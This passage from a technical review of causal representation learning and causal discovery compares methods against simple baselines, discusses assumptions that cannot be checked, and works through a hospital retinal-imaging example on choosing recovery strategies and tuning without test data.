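Yao and colleagues take this as support for their theory of how invariance identifies factors, but there is a simpler explanation. Each video has only one treatment, so a penalty that evens out errors between videos also tends to even them out between treatments, whether or not any code isolates grooming. The ERM baseline was also weak. In a similar setting, Cadei and colleagues reached a bias of 18% just by picking the most accurate ordinary model from a large pool. This suggests that DomainBed's lesson about careful baselines applies here too.

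### Untried gene perturbations

Cell biologists can test predictions about new interventions directly, by using CRISPR to switch on one or two genes and measuring how the activity of thousands of others changes. In *Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) used data from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained seven deep learning models on all the single activations and half the pairs, then tested them on the remaining 62 pairs.

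One of the seven was CPA, the compositional perturbation autoencoder, a disentangled model designed to separate a cell's initial state from the effect of each perturbation so that users can recombine them. The main baseline adds the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If one activation doubles a gene's activity and another triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase for the pair.

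All seven models had larger errors than this baseline, which used no data from pairs. By design, the baseline can't predict interactions, where two activations together have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The deep models should have had an advantage there, but none of them predicted interactions better than a rule that always assumes no change from untreated cells.

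The additive rule did best without recovering any latent factors, so a good prediction for an untried pair is not evidence of recovery. CPA's larger error does not prove that its codes were entangled, because a model might separate the factors on familiar data and still fail to combine them correctly in a new case, as in the experiments with unseen combinations of shape and colour. CPA also has no identifiability guarantee for these data, so its result does not test the theorems about interventions.

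## Choosing a method when its assumptions cannot be checked

Anyone choosing a method for field data has to accept some of its assumptions without checking them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of methods that search for causal graphs, recommends first specifying the causal question and then deciding which restrictions are scientifically credible. Those restrictions determine how detailed an answer to expect. In representation learning, the corresponding choice is between component-wise and block-wise recovery.

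### What the data can show

| Assumption | What a user can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Enough environments | Their number | How many factors vary, and so how many environments the theorem requires |
| Environments that differ enough | Differences in the images and, with labels, in the diagnoses | Whether the unseen factors vary in enough separate ways |
| The right invariance | Whether it holds across the training environments | Whether it will hold in the next one |
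| Independent factors | Very little without labels for the factors | Whether a code represents one factor or a mixture |
| An invertible mixing function | Very little without labels or a simulator | Whether different factor values can produce the same image |

It is hard to test whether factors are independent, because a model can usually mix correlated factors into independent codes. Data from several environments helps a little, because a single encoder must make the codes independent in all of them, which may be impossible if the correlations differ. A bad fit may therefore be a sign that the factors are correlated, but poor training could also explain it.

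Some checks are possible before training. Behnam and Wang use a permutation test to see whether the environments differ enough to distinguish the three causal structures that SaCRL considers. *Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider set of checks for methods that infer causal graphs from time series. It tests for trends, gaps, nonlinearity and strong similarity between successive observations, which can leave a year of daily readings with only as much information as about 20 independent ones. It cannot test for hidden common causes directly, so it checks for variables that nearly duplicate one another and for relations that drift over time, though both can have other explanations.

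The software converts most of these measurements into a probability of failure, R, and recommends running a method only if

R < (u₊ + u₀) / (u₊ + u₋).

Here u₊ is the value of a successful analysis, u₋ the loss from a failed one and u₀ the loss from not running one. If u₊ = 1, u₋ = 9 and u₀ = 1, the limit is 2/10, or 20%. In tests on simulated data, the software recommended no method for 78% of the datasets with severe violations. Its probabilities come from simulations with only linear relations, so nonlinearity triggers a separate warning but does not affect R.

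### A procedure for comparing candidates

1. Decide whether each factor needs its own code. Component-wise recovery is necessary for changing the lighting in a photograph without changing the signs of disease. Block-wise recovery may be enough for removing everything that differs between hospitals.
2. List each candidate's assumptions, checking both its theorem and its code, since the code may assume more.
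3. Build semi-synthetic data. For example, brighten and blur real photographs by known amounts, starting with a control that satisfies every assumption.
4. Break one assumption at a time, in several steps, and plot the error at each step. Use a score that matches the promised kind of recovery, as Joshi and colleagues advise.
5. Run ERM, a random encoder and a supervised network on the same data.
6. Spend the label budget on cases where the remaining candidates disagree.

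In the third step, only the added changes are known, because the original photographs already differ in brightness and sharpness. Choosing originals with similar exposure reduces this problem.

The small steps matter because methods can fail abruptly. *TCD-Arena* (2026) builds a robustness profile for every time-series method it tests by increasing the severity of each violation. According to Ruiz and colleagues, each method tolerated violations up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy dropped steeply. A test at one mild level could therefore make a method look safer than it is.

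For the last step, suppose two classifiers give different yes-or-no diagnoses for 10% of photographs. The other 90% can't affect which classifier is more accurate. If experts label 100 disagreements and classifier A is right in 60 of them, its overall accuracy is higher by about 10% × (60% − 40%) = 2 percentage points. If they labelled photographs at random instead, they would need about 1,000 labels to cover 100 disagreements. They still need to label a smaller random sample to find errors that both classifiers make.

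### A ranking by robustness

In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods under eight violations of their assumptions, in more than 70,000 experiments. The methods estimate the causal graph between variables that have already been measured, which is easier than finding the variables in images.

The table shows the average number of arrows that each method added, missed or reversed in ten-variable graphs with linear relations. NOTEARS is a differentiable method, meaning it gradually adjusts a whole graph to fit the data. PC uses independence tests. Var-SortnRegress orders the variables by their variance and then runs regressions.

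| Data | NOTEARS | PC | Var-SortnRegress | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.5 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 27.9 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 25.9 |
| Standardised variables | 18.0 | 12.4 | 30.7 | 26.7 |
| Nonlinear relations | 19.0 | 17.1 | 15.6 | 28.3 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that differentiable methods are robust to the common violations, except for changes of scale, which is a serious exception. In the control data, variance tends to grow from cause to effect, so a variable's scale indicates its place in the graph. Standardising the variables removes this clue without changing any causal relation. NOTEARS then makes 12 times as many errors, while PC's result stays the same. Units are often arbitrary in real data, so a user should standardise the variables before relying on this ranking.

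The claim of robustness to nonlinear relations is also doubtful. DirectLiNGAM, another method in the comparison, had an error of 20.0 on these data in every run. This suggests that every graph had 20 arrows and DirectLiNGAM found none of them. If so, NOTEARS, with an error of 19.0, did barely better than a method that draws no arrows. An empty graph would have been a stricter baseline than a random one.

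The way control data are simulated can determine which method performs best. When Yi and colleagues generated nonlinear data with a Gaussian process, the CAM method made 4.7 errors and NOTEARS-MLP made 12.4. When they used a small neural network instead, CAM made 12.4 and NOTEARS-MLP made 8.1. The simulated relations should therefore resemble those in the application as closely as possible.

The scores are optimistic for all methods because Yi and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset, which requires knowing the true graph. They also call a method robust if it performs well under a violation, however much worse it does than in the control. Measurement error added 11 errors for NOTEARS and only seven for PC, but NOTEARS still made fewer errors in total. The total matters more for choosing a method, while the increase helps to explain why a method fails.

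### Four hospitals and three changing factors

Suppose four hospitals photograph patients' retinas, and three factors differ between them: room brightness, camera sharpness and vessel damage. A component-wise guarantee that requires 2n + 1 domains for n factors would need seven hospitals.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, prove that n + 1 environments are enough to recover the changing factors as a block. To see why, take a code whose distribution the model keeps the same at every hospital. Comparing hospital B with hospital A gives

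a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + a₃Δ₃ = 0,

where aᵢ is the rate at which true factor i changes with that code, and Δᵢ is the difference between the hospitals in the slope of the factor's log density. Hospitals C and D each give another equation. If the three equations are independent, all three rates must be zero, so the changing factors depend only on the other codes.

Four hospitals can still be too few to meet the condition. Suppose the factors follow normal distributions that differ only in their averages. Compared with hospital A, the averages for brightness, sharpness and damage are higher by (1, 0, 1) at B, (0, 1, 1) at C and (1, 1, 2) at D. The shift at D is the sum of the shifts at B and C, so D adds no new equation. If the shift at D were (1, 1, 0) instead, the condition would hold. The hospitals can't calculate these shifts directly because the factors are unseen, but average image brightness and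 sharpness give rough estimates for two of the three factors.

Li, Cai and colleagues also varied the number of environments in simulations with two changing factors, for which component-wise recovery requires five environments and block-wise recovery three. MCC was about 0.90 with five or more environments, 0.85 with four, 0.81 with three and 0.62 with two. The drop from five to four was small, but the standard deviation rose from about 0.01 to 0.15, so the result depended heavily on which environments were available.

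The hospitals have four main options:

| Option | Additional data | Possible result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit three more hospitals | Unlabelled photographs | A separate code for each changing factor | The new hospitals may be too similar to the old ones |
| Accept block-wise recovery | None | Brightness, sharpness and damage as one block | Damage stays mixed with the other two |
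| Label some cases | Expert ratings of vessel damage | A code for damage | Rare combinations may have few labels |
| Use ERM | None, if diagnoses are available | A predictor of disease | It may rely on brightness |

Even data from seven hospitals may not be enough to separate the factors. It won't be enough if the factors are normally distributed and only their averages differ between hospitals. If the factors influence one another, the condition of Ng and colleagues requires eight to ten hospitals.

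Additional diagnoses can sometimes substitute for additional hospitals. Li, Cai and colleagues extend their theorem by counting combinations of environment and label, so four hospitals with two diagnoses give eight combinations. Component-wise recovery of three factors requires seven combinations with six independent differences among them. If disease shifts the parameters of the factors' distributions by the same amount in every hospital, the eight combinations provide only four independent differences, three between hospitals and one between diagnoses.

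Block-wise recovery alone is a poor choice here because vessel damage is a sign of the disease, and discarding the block that differs between hospitals would discard that sign too. If the third changing factor were the camera's colour tint instead, discarding the whole block would be sensible. Even then, keeping traces of the changing factors out of the remaining codes requires a further assumption about how the hospitals vary.

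The best plan is probably to start with ERM and have experts rate vessel damage in a few hundred photographs. The hospitals can then fit a small model from the block's codes to the ratings, much as a few labels repaired mixed codes in the Shapes3D experiments. The sample should include severe damage in dim photographs and mild damage in bright ones, or the model may learn brightness instead. The extra complexity is worthwhile only if this model beats ERM at a hospital left out of training. Recruiting three more hospitals makes sense mainly if someone also needs separate codes for brightness and sharpness.

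If the system will be used at one new hospital, unlabelled photographs from that hospital may be the most useful addition. On PACS, the block-wise method of Li, Cai and colleagues reached 93.9% with unlabelled images from the test style, compared with 76.7% for a network trained only on the other styles. Some of this gain comes from other parts of the method, since a component-wise competitor with the same unlabelled images reached 93.4%.

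### Choosing settings without the test hospital

A hospital left out of training is meant to represent one that nobody has seen, so researchers should not use its labels to choose the strength of a penalty. On Colored MNIST, for example, tuning on the test images reveals that the model should ignore colour, which an invariance method is supposed to learn without them.

Tuning also favors settings that score well by chance. Suppose four settings are all 70% accurate at the test hospital, and researchers compare them on 200 photographs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the four would score about 73% on average, and the best of 20 such settings would score about 76%. Using the same photographs for every setting makes the errors correlated, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

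With four hospitals, researchers can set hospital D aside for a single final test. They train on two of the others, check the settings on the third, rotate the roles and finally retrain on all three. Because they choose the settings using models trained on only two hospitals, those settings may not be the best ones for the final model, which is trained on three. SaCRL, for example, was much less reliable with two environments than with three.

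If some labels from D will be available in practice, researchers can tune on some of them and test on the rest. They should then give ERM the same labels and describe the result as adaptation to a known hospital.

### How far to trust a confidence score

Behnam and Wang judge SaCRL's choices on PACS by the margin between its two largest weights. They look up how often the choice was correct in synthetic runs with similar margins.

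| Test style | Margin | Correct synthetic runs with similar margins |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.47 | 62 of 72 (86.1%) |
| Sketches | 0.38 | 62 of 72 (86.1%) |
| Art paintings | 0.28 | 39 of 60 (65.0%) |
| Cartoons | 0.17 | 39 of 60 (65.0%) |

The 86.1% figure for SaCRL applies to synthetic data that fit one of the three structures, so it is not the chance that SaCRL is right about the photographs. SaCRL's own test rejected all three structures on PACS, so there may be no right answer for it to find. The number of runs is also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 76–92% and 52–76%.

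The margin also depends on β, the setting that controls how sharply SaCRL favours the best structure. With violations of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the margin is 0.63 at β = 50 but 0.26 at β = 20. The same evidence would correspond to an accuracy of 95% at β = 50 and 65% at β = 20, so the table is valid only for the settings that produced it.

On the published Bayesian networks, SaCRL was right in 54 of 60 runs on the three tests with average margins between 0.35 and 0.45, and in 32 of 40 on the two with margins of 0.18 and 0.25. Both results are better than expected from the synthetic runs, but Behnam and Wang chose tests in which the structures were easy to distinguish.

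A small margin is therefore a good reason not to rely on the chosen structure, but a large margin supports it only weakly. Users can improve the estimate by repeating the calibration on semi-synthetic data from their own application. Agreement between random starts is no substitute, because all five runs can agree even when none of the structures is correct.

### Violations nobody thought to test

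A stress test covers only the violations its designer imagined, and a designer can miss some, such as the angle-dependent noise in the light tunnel. Gamella and colleagues see a conflict of interest when researchers validate a method only on synthetic data they produced themselves. Having someone else design the tests would help. So would combining violations, as Yi and colleagues do in additional experiments.

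A random sample of labelled cases can reveal problems that nobody predicted. If experts check 300 randomly chosen photographs and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds whatever causes the errors, but only for the hospital and period that the sample represents. The check also tests only the model's predictions, not its codes, unless the experts can measure the factors themselves.

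### Better theory or better engineering

Gamella and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly responded to the lack of real applications by proving theorems under weaker assumptions. They think the theory is already quite advanced and "not the only bottleneck". They want researchers to put equal effort into robust, reproducible and efficient implementations, because without them nobody can tell what the real obstacles are.

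Other researchers continue to weaken the assumptions. Ng and colleagues allow general changes between environments and a very broad class of mixing functions. In their reproducibility checklist, they mark the analysis of running time and sample size as not applicable because the work focuses on identifiability theory. Li, Cai and colleagues name conditional independence as the next assumption to relax.

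The hospital example shows why weakening assumptions can be useful, since needing four hospitals instead of seven could make a project feasible. But a weaker assumption helps only if the method works when its current assumptions hold. In the light tunnel, contrastive CRL failed only on real images, so it needs both theory and code that can handle realistic noise. CITRIS and the multiview method had serious failures even in simulation, so better training and more suitable networks are more urgent for them.
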